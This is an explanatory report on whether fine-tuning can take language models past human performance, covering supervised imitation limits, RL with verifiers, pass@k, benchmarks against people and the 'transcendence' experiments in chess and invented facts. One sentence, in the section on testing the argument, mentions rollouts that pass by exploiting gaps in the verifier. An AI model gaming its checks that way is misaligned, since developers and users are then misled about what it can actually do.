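# Fine-tuning language models past human performance: the limit of human-written data and what people still add

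## What does it mean to fine-tune a model past human performance?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning is further training that turns the result into an assistant, a programmer or a solver of maths problems. It depended on people at first because, as Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody else could supply good enough answers. For most tasks, developers now get better example answers from strong models than from human writers. Whether a model can become better than people depends largely on where its training data comes from and how developers separate good answers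 from bad ones.

### One problem under each kind of training

Take the question "What are the last three digits of 7^2026?" The answer is 649. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, because 7^20 ends in 001. Since 2026 is 101 × 20 + 6, 7^2026 ends in the same three digits as 7^6, which is 117,649.

A model that has only been pretrained continues this question plausibly. It may work out the answer, or it may write a second exercise, about powers of 9, because textbooks often follow one exercise with another.

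Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given example answers, token by token. A tutor writes out the solution above, and training raises the probability of each of the tutor's tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimises the loss

−Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where π is the probability that the model assigns. A token with probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss; once its probability has risen to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. The last single digit of the powers of 7 repeats every four steps, and a careless tutor who assumed the same of the last three would write 049. SFT would pull the model towards 049 just as hard. A model that learns only by copying human-written data therefore tends to stay near the level of the people who wrote it,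 a tendency that goes here by the name of the imitation ceiling.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without the tutor's text. The model makes its own attempts at the question, some procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is a rollout. For 7^2026 the scoring can be a few lines of code that compare the final number in the rollout with 649 and return 1 or 0. Such a procedure is a verifier; for a computer program the verifier is usually a test suite, and for a formal proof it is a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training of this kind, although earlier work had done the same for maths alone. It kept the existing RL objective and put a verification function in the place of the reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers human judges prefer. In the form that *DéjàQ*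 (2026) gives, training maximises the average over rollouts y of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the verifier's score (1 or 0), the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for each question and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts end in the correct answer, 649. The average score is 0.125, so the two correct rollouts are 0.875 above it and become more likely, while the other fourteen are 0.125 below it and become less likely. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average and the question provides no training signal. The survey also reports that SFT on demonstrations usually comes before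 RL, so a model has normally learned partly by imitation before RLVR starts.

Search means using computation to make many attempts, or explore many lines of play, to find a better answer than the model's first one. Its simplest form is to sample a hundred solutions and keep one that passes the verifier. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the verifier matters. Its model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability raised the figure to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. The model is long out of date, but this gap is why checking answers is central to the rest of the subject. Search alone doesn't change the model's weights, but developers can also train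 the model on what search has found and then search again from the improved model, a loop that researchers call expert iteration.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten is in a very different position from a model that never solves it, and a single attempt will often fail to tell the two apart. The measure pass@k does so: it is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

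pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's success rate on a problem is 10%, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%, so pass@16 is about 81.5%. A GRPO group of 16 rollouts has the same chance of containing at least one success to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computation used on the problem is wasted.

Experimenters have to estimate p. Putting the observed rate into the formula gives a result that is, on average, too low. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. With 20 correct attempts out of 200, this gives about 83% for k = 16. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break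 this assumption by counting the test cases of one submitted program as separate attempts.

Chen and colleagues give three problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With sixteen attempts, the model solves the second problem 95% of the time and the third 8% of the time. With a hundred attempts, it solves the third 39% of the time. Even the third problem is therefore not hard in the sense used later in this report, where a hard problem is one whose pass@k stays close to zero even for large k.

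A high pass@k can also come from luck. If the question about 7^2026 had required only the last digit, a program that picked digits at random would be right 10% of the time and reach the same 81% in sixteen attempts. Requiring three digits cuts the chance that a random guess is right to one in a thousand.

### Four meanings of "human level"

Published claims that a model has passed human performance differ a good deal in which people they compare it with. The lowest bar in common use is the average annotator, the typical person a company pays to label data or write answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that some of the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, came from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions per task, and that in one case the pay averaged $3.60 an hour. A higher bar is the best annotator in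 the same pool.

Human performance can also mean that of the best specialists, who usually don't do annotation work. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, according to the benchmark's makers (cited in Cunningham, 2023, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*). On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the exam's makers estimated, without measuring it directly, that specialists would score 89.8%. A model that scores 60% on MMLU is well above the crowd workers but well below the estimate for specialists, so whether it has passed human performance depends on which group it is compared with.

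The fourth and highest bar is the best result any person has achieved. For a maths problem with a known solution, the bar is a solution. An open problem has no solution yet, so one valid proof would pass the bar.

Comparing a model with people requires choosing both whom to compare it with and how to combine their results. Cunningham distinguishes four senses of "superhuman" for a given group. The computer's error may be smaller than that of the average person, everyone's averaged answer, the single best person, or whoever is best on each question. The last is the most demanding, since no one person gives all the best answers.

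Writers on general AI have not settled either choice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the median human as its reference. The "Levels of AGI" scale, as restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), defines "expert" as the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "superhuman" as better than all humans. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and placing the system on the distribution of their scores. They prefer the 99th percentile to the top score as a mark of near-complete superiority, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. That is a fair statistical point, but a claim that a model has passed the best people is about the top of the range.

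Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much the answers can vary for one model on one test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gathered around forty exceptional maths undergraduates and subject specialists at MIT. Working in eight teams, they had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025.

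| Who sets the bar | Share of the 23 questions solved | Did o4-mini (22%) pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Yes |
| Best team | 26% | No |
| All eight teams together | 35% | No |
| The people who wrote the questions | 100% | No |

An average team is much harder to beat than an average annotator, so the model comfortably passed the first meaning of human level. It failed the last one completely, because it solved no question that every team had missed, and someone had already solved each of the 23. The third row counts a question as solved if any of eight teams solved it. Epoch AI notes that this gives the people something like pass@8, while the model had one attempt. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts.

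Models have since moved up this ladder. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which places people and models on one scale of benchmark difficulty, estimates that models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. These estimates cover only technical and scientific benchmarks, and most of the human groups are placed on the scale using two to four scores each. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling the old recipe for a reasoning test obsolete. That recipe was a set of text-only, easily graded tasks that take a few hours and that experts do better than models.

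New tests now target the fourth meaning. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), going past everything that people had done on those two problems. By 29 October, the list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had grown to 17 solutions by any person or machine, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

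### The argument and what would test it

The first half of the argument about human data is that a model can pass human level in some areas by training on data that it finds by search and a verifier checks. *Beyond Human Data* describes good human-written data as limited in quantity and diversity, and tests a way round this on maths and programming tasks: sample answers from the model, keep those that pass a check, fine-tune on them, and repeat. David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case for systems that learn mainly from their own experience. The check matters because, according to Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, a model trained on synthetic data cannot outperform the model that generated it. A verifier adds information that the generating model did not reliably have, namely which of its answers are right.

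People are still needed where the model cannot yet solve the task. As the GRPO arithmetic above shows, there is nothing to reinforce when no rollout succeeds. According to Lambert, synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential at the frontier of capability, both for establishing the right answers and for guiding training. This is a textbook author's reading of current practice, and it needs experiments to support it.

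The best evidence for the first half would be a model that trains on its own checked attempts and then exceeds a level of human performance set in advance. The test problems should be ones it cannot have seen, and it should get the same number of tries as the people. It should also beat a copy of itself trained with SFT on human solutions to the same training problems, since otherwise the gain might come from the problems alone. Gains that disappear on fresh problems, or rollouts that pass by exploiting gaps in the verifier, would be evidence against it.

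A common objection is that RL may only teach a model to do in one attempt what it could already do in sixteen. In the 10% example, that would raise the model's first-try success rate from 10% to about 81% without enabling it to solve any new problems. The model would still go from far below specialists who manage 50% to well above them. Greater reliability is therefore enough to pass the average annotator and often the best specialist. To pass the best that any person has achieved, the model has to produce at least one correct answer that nobody had found.

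The second half of the claim can be tested on hard problems where RL alone makes no progress. The claim gains support if adding human solutions, hints or opening steps to the training lets the model start improving, and it then solves similar problems without help. It loses support if more sampling or training on a series of easier problems works as well. The kind of help matters too, because people can contribute to problems they haven't solved. Nobody could have given a model the solution to an open Erdős problem, but Thomas Bloom picked the 68 conjectures out of 652 open problems and reviewed the Lean statements that software had drafted. If hints from a stronger model work as well as hints from a person, the weaker model still needs outside help, but that help doesn't have to come from people.

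## Why does training on human-written answers set a ceiling?

*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a model trained by imitation can only get as good as the person it copies. But the mathematics of SFT shows that a model that copies several people perfectly performs at their average, which is below the best of them. Experiments also suggest that part of the ceiling comes from how people write down their answers and has little to do with their ability.

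### Where the SFT loss leads

Suppose that many people answer the same question, and let q(y) be the share of them who write answer y. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to that whole answer, the SFT loss averaged over the writers is

L(π) = −Σ q(y) log π(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π).

H(q), the entropy of the writers' answers, measures how much those answers vary, and training can't change it. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers'. It is never negative and is zero only when π(y) = q(y) for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer, including the bad ones, exactly as often as the writers do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states the same equivalence and relates SFT to behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to mimic an expert's choices.

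Suppose three annotators each answer the question once, and their answers score 9, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each answer makes up a third of the data, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each one with probability 1/3. The model's answers then average 6 points, and its loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. A better model might give the 9-point answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its answers would average 8.1 points, but its loss would be 1.61. Further SFT on the same three answers would lower that loss by bringing the average score back down to 6.

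Ten thousand more answers from the same annotators would not change the proportions. They would only make the average more precise. The average of 30 answers drawn at random from this pool is typically about 0.45 points away from 6, and with 3,000 answers the gap shrinks to about 0.045. Selecting answers can raise the average. Dropping the weakest annotator raises it to 7.5, and keeping only the best one raises it to 9. No selection can raise it above 9, because the data contain no better answers.

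Real models copy imperfectly. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that if the KL term has size ε, the model's average quality differs from that of its data by at most

(r_max − r_min) · √(ε/2),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible scores. On the scale from 0 to 10, ε = 0.02 keeps the model within one point of the annotators' average. This is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because ε adds up over all the tokens of an answer, and once it reaches 2 the bound covers the whole scale. It also applies only to the questions in the training set. Li and colleagues claim no upper limit for new questions, and some models do beat the people whose data they learned from.

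The loss doesn't show which of the three answers was worth 9. Li and colleagues put that information into the prompt. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on answers paired with a goal that each answer had met, such as writing a correct program with an efficiency score above a given threshold. When they asked the model for high scores on a programming test, 77.7% of its programs were correct, compared with 72.3% after ordinary SFT, and its efficiency score was 0.714, compared with 0.563. Both models learned by predicting the next token of existing answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) concludes more generally that the same supervised loss works on human answers, on answers found by search, and on samples filtered by a score. The ceiling therefore depends on the data, and comparisons between SFT and RL mean little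 unless they specify where the SFT data came from.

### What Meta's annotators could write and what they could judge

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes both limits, the average and the maximum. Meta's developers found that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write. A model fine-tuned on their answers learns all of that variation, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". They added that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". In the example above, the tail end is the answer worth 3 and the cap is the answer worth 9.

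They also argued that comparing two answers is easier than writing one, much as people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. An annotator who writes 6-point answers may well see that a 9-point answer is better. Following this reasoning, Meta's developers stopped after 27,540 written answers and collected about 1.4 million comparisons, or 51 for each written answer. They did so partly because a manual check of 180 examples found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the human-written ones.

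This is weak evidence for the ceiling. The developers didn't vary the annotators' skill to measure its effect on the model. In the check of 180 examples, the model performed at about the annotators' level, as the theory predicts, but that doesn't show that SFT couldn't have taken it further.

Other developers also shifted people from writing answers to judging them. By 2024, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described a new standard recipe in which people supplied preferences and models wrote most of the example answers. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, was quoted there as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences.

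### Skill, scarcity and form

The skill of the writers, the shortage of good writers, and the form in which they write all limit human-written data, and each limit has a different remedy.

People can't write better answers than their skill lets them find, and they pass on their mistakes along with their knowledge. In preliminary tests for *REL*, Simonds and Lau (2024) found that when training solutions contained human algebra slips, the model began to make errors in calculations it had previously got right. Careful checking removes such slips, but going past the best writer takes another source of answers, or a way to recognise a better answer when the model produces one.

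Good human-written answers are scarce mostly because they are expensive. Developers who want only the 9-point answers have to throw away two thirds of what the three annotators write. Meta did something similar on a larger scale, and its results improved when it set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets in favour of a smaller set of its own. Simonds and Lau say that full records of mathematical problem-solving are prohibitively expensive to collect because the work usually takes graduate-level mathematicians, and their own dataset had 100 records. When good writers are in short supply, developers either hire weaker ones, which lowers the average quality of the answers, or leave some subjects uncovered. A larger budget would help with both problems, but only up to the level of the best writers.

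The form of human-written answers is a limit even when the writer is excellent, because finished solutions leave out most of the work. An expert's solution to the 7^2026 problem might begin "Since 7^20 ends in 001". To find the exponent 20, the expert may have worked out on scrap paper that 7^4 ends in 401, 7^8 in 801, 7^12 in 201, 7^16 in 601 and 7^20 in 001. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it has to write out the steps of a long calculation. SFT on the finished solution makes the model more likely to state the 20 straight away, but not to write the steps that would lead to the right number in a new problem.

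Simonds and Lau tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. They trained one version on the competition's official solutions, which go directly to the answer, and another on worked solutions that included brainstorming, false starts and checks. The model answered 6.66% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning. After training on official solutions, it scored 4–6% regardless of how many were used, including 5.56% with 1,000. It scored 18.89% after training on 100 worked solutions.

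The official solutions were correct, came from the same competition, and outnumbered the worked ones ten to one, so a lack of skill or data doesn't explain why they failed to help. The most likely cause is their form. The lengths of the model's answers support this. After training on worked solutions, the model wrote an average of 2,152 tokens per answer, up from 826. With official solutions, its answers became shorter as the training data grew, and Simonds and Lau suspect that this is why it did worse. Part of the apparent ceiling therefore came from the model copying people who left out steps they didn't need to write down.

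The experiment was small. Simonds and Lau describe three runs on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and the percentages fit 6, 5 and 17 correct answers out of 90. Elsewhere they describe the test questions as coming from 2023 and earlier, the same years as the training problems. If so, memorised answers could have inflated the scores, although they should have helped the model trained on official solutions too. A more serious problem is that the worked solutions weren't purely human. The paper's first author talked through each problem aloud, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded the transcript, and human editors then revised it. Since o1-mini was a reasoning model, some of the gain may have come from copying a stronger model.

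In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried training on worked solutions written by people. Their volunteers, all former competition solvers, wrote out their thinking on 50 problems at about 3,000 tokens each. They then revised the set three times, first adding marked false starts, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. Du and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each version and, for comparison, on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model already trained to reason at length. They tested the fine-tuned models on 256 competition problems.

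| Training data (50 solutions each) | Correct on a single attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human-written, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Reasoning model's correct solutions | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model's incorrect solutions | 21.2% | 33.6% |

These results suggest that asking people to show their working is not enough. Qwen2.5-32B learned far more from the reasoning model's wrong solutions than from experienced competitors' right ones, so the cause was something in how the solutions proceed rather than the skill of whoever wrote them. Removing stock phrases such as "but wait" from the reasoning model's solutions made little difference, so those phrases don't explain the result either.

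Du and colleagues suggest that 50 examples written by several people in different styles were too inconsistent for the model to learn from. The majority-vote results fit that explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model without long-form reasoning, scored 16.1% by majority vote and 11.7% on single attempts. The model trained on the first human version came close to the voting score but got less than half the single-attempt score. It could apparently find many of the same answers, but less reliably. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also traces much of the weakness usually blamed on SFT to the data. Models trained with the ordinary SFT loss generalised well when the prompts were varied and the demonstrations showed the reasoning.

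Even with better form, human examples still limit the techniques a model uses. Simonds and Lau then trained GPT-4o over several rounds on solutions it had written with hints and corrections. Its accuracy rose from 22.2% after training on the human examples to 27.8%, but it used a method, such as solving a simpler version of the problem first, only if the human examples had shown it.

### What comparisons can add

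The case for going beyond the writers with RL from human feedback (RLHF) rests on the difference between writing and judging. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on the three annotators gives each of their answers 33% of the time and, one time in a hundred, combines things it learned in pretraining into an answer worth 10. More SFT on the annotators' answers would push that 1% towards zero, because none of them wrote it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best outcome of RL gives each answer a probability proportional to

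π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the model before RL and r(y) is the reward model's score. If the scores are right and β is 0.2, the 10-point answer rises from 1% to 82% and the average quality to 9.8. No annotator had to write that answer. They only had to make comparisons from which the reward model could learn to score it highest.

RL adds no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, training a reward model on comparisons and then running RL gives the same result as fitting the model to the comparisons directly. Both methods' advantage over SFT therefore starts with the data, because comparisons contain information about which answer is better that demonstrations lack. In practice, training a reward model first usually works better than direct fitting. Swamy and colleagues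 tested several explanations on a summarisation task and found most support for the idea that learning to judge answers well is simpler than learning to write good ones.

How far this takes a model past its writers in practice is uncertain, and depends on how accurate the reward model is and how far the writers fall short of the best available answer. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) studies the conditions in theory. A simple version follows from assuming that the reward model's scores are never wrong by more than e points. It can then overrate a poor answer by e and underrate the best one by e, so the answer it ranks highest is at most 2e points below the best available. If the writers average 6 and the best available answer is worth 10, RL is sure to beat their average as long as e is under 2. If the writers average 9, e has to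 be under 0.5.

Reward models are least reliable where such precision matters. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with human raters on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible, which is barely better than chance. Developers also work hard to make their demonstrations good, which leaves less room for a model to improve on them.

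Some of RLHF's gains may come from repairing a weakness of SFT. During SFT the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. An early mistake can then lead to situations that the training data never covered. In the classic worst case, a model with error rate ε per step accumulates a total error of order T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε if it practises on its own output and receives corrections. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, these formulas give 1 and 0.01. RL also trains the model on its own output, so it may bring a model that has fallen below the people who wrote its training answers back up to their level.

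Meta's results are compatible with this reading, since the reward scores of its SFT model were already approaching those of the RLHF versions. Swamy and colleagues are sceptical of the usual account of learning to recover from mistakes, because a language model can only add tokens and can't undo a mistake without some way to backtrack. Raters could help settle the matter by comparing the model's answers to new questions, before and after RLHF, with the annotators' own. If the gain came only from repairing mistakes, the model would match the annotators but not surpass them.

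## When does a model trained only on human data beat the people who wrote it?

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform every one of them if they make different mistakes, or if each writes mostly about what they know best. This is consistent with the mathematics of SFT, because developers can choose how to draw answers even from a model that copies its writers perfectly, and a model trained on the work of many specialists covers more subjects than any one of them.

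Zhang, Zhu and colleagues named the effect in *Transcendence* (2024). A model transcends its sources if its average score on a test is higher than that of the best person whose work it learned from.

### Temperature and the majority vote

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the options a model considers likely. At temperature τ, the sampling program raises each option's probability p_i to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

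p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

Suppose a model has learned exactly how often players choose each move in two chess positions. In the first, 40% choose the right move and 20% choose each of three wrong moves. In the second, 50% make the same mistake, 30% find the right move and 20% play something else.

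| Temperature | Chance of the right move when mistakes differ | Chance of the right move when players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain copying) | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A temperature close to 0 therefore works like a vote among the players, in which the most popular move wins. If four fifths of all positions are like the first one and the rest are like the second, copying picks the right move 38% of the time and the vote picks it 80% of the time. The vote beats every player who is right in fewer than 80% of positions, but it loses to a player who is right in 85% because it gives that player's choices no extra weight.

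Sampling at a low temperature is less like taking a vote when answers are long, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose 60% of written solutions to a maths problem are correct but begin in five different ways, 12% each, while the other 40% are wrong and all begin the same way. At a temperature close to 0, the model begins the way the wrong solutions do, because that beginning is the most common. To take a vote, developers have to sample many complete solutions and count the final answers.

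Majority voting also has a limit. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths questions from each of three open reasoning models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so for most of the failures, no way of choosing among the samples could have helped.

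### What the theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can fit any distribution, and experts who all answer every question equally often. Under these assumptions, the model can't beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its score is the average of the experts' scores. At low temperatures, it beats the best expert exactly when its most likely answers score higher, on average, than the best expert's answers.

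Zhang and colleagues prove that the most likely answer is a good one in two cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks an option at random. In the other, each expert is always right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two areas.

With ten such specialists, one for each of ten areas, and four options per question, each specialist answers every question in their own area correctly and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 32.5%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the right option gets 32.5% of the answers and each wrong one gets 22.5%. A model that always picks the most common answer therefore scores 100%.

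The proof depends on the non-specialists guessing at random, which spreads their answers evenly across the options. If the nine non-specialists instead chose one wrong option 40% of the time and each of the other three options, including the right one, 20% of the time, that wrong option would get 36% of the answers and the right one 28%. The model would then score zero, even though an expert on every question had contributed to its data.

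### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformers, called ChessFormer, on games from the online chess site Lichess. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, one from those up to 1300 and one from those up to 1500. The models predicted the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths that the experimenters had rated on the Lichess scale.

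At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% on average under the usual rating formula. The models passed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6% in games by the model trained on the weakest players. The lower temperature also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

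The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less diverse, because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. However, they measured this only in positions that occur more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Players may also agree more because more of them find the right move. Another possible explanation for the model's result is that a network with 50 million parameters and no view of the board can't play much better than 1500, whatever human games it learns from. Training larger models on the same three datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

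A later model gives only indirect evidence about stronger players. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. The model always plays its highest-scoring legal move (temperature 0). It reached 1837 against Stockfish, and a version trained further on games by players rated at least 2200 reached 1890. Stockfish's scale doesn't match Lichess ratings, so these numbers can't show whether either version beat the players it learned from. Badanin describes the model as far weaker than a somewhat larger network that also plays without search but learned from an engine's evaluations, so size is unlikely to be what limits the model.

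### Three ways to combine what people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform the people who wrote its training data, one of which is the vote. They tested each on a network of invented facts, so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. Simulated experts with a mixture of true and false beliefs produced paragraphs stating those beliefs. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts. Each of the three ways required a different kind of diversity in the data.

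Skill denoising works as a majority vote, so it requires people who make different errors. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made errors independently, a model trained on data from 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. This happened because about twenty experts agreed on each true fact, while the errors of the other eighty were scattered over many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

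Skill selection needs people with different specialities who mostly keep to them, and it can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 50%. If specialists write 95% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text perfectly scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%. The rule that plain copying can't beat the best writer doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone answers every question equally often. The model falls short of Cunningham's strictest standard, since sending each question to the right specialist would score 90%.

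In the experiment on selection, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet with enough experts the model's answers were almost all correct. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about things outside their speciality. Books and websites come partly from people who chose their subjects, while paid annotators often answer whatever question they get, so people write within their speciality more in pretraining data than in many SFT datasets.

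Skill generalization means answering questions that no single contributor could answer. For example, if one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, neither alone can name the birthplace of the book's author. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. When a question combined facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of these combined examples. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised accuracy to 37%, but varying the wording of the combined examples made no difference.

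Writing out the intermediate fact, such as the author's name, raised accuracy to over 60%. The task is then closer to selection, because some expert knew each step.

These experiments show how a model can outperform the best single contributor, but not how it can beat the best result anyone has achieved. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues say their chess results come from removing errors and give no evidence of new abstract reasoning. A vote can only pick an answer that some contributors gave. Combining facts can produce a new answer, but in this experiment it was the hardest and least reliable of the three routes.

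### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues more generally against a ceiling, because predicting what a person will write can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each product of two prime numbers comes before the primes themselves. Someone who writes "7387, 83, 89" only has to multiply 83 by 89, but a model that sees 7387 has to factor it to predict 83 reliably. Guessing evenly among the 21 two-digit primes adds 3.04 to the model's loss on 83, while factoring adds almost nothing, so training rewards an ability that the writer never used.

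Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists report results they have already seen, whereas a model that has read only the methods has to forecast them. People also spend hours revising a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's errors, which doesn't make her equally prone to error herself.

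The argument shows that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any model surpasses that level. Yudkowsky himself says GPT won't succeed at factoring large products. A critic replying under his essay argues that a description of the training task doesn't settle what kind of system the training produces. Experiments are needed to find out how much ability pretraining builds.

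Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested something close to the example of the scientific paper. They took 200 recent abstracts and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Fifteen language models, each choosing the version to which it gave the higher probability, picked the real one 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, rising to 66.2% for those who rated themselves most expert on the item. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the result, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

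In the same study, models fine-tuned for conversation did about two to four percentage points worse than the pretrained models they came from. Fine-tuning can therefore hide some of the ability a model gained in pretraining. SFT on weak answers trains a model to imitate them, even if it is capable of better ones.

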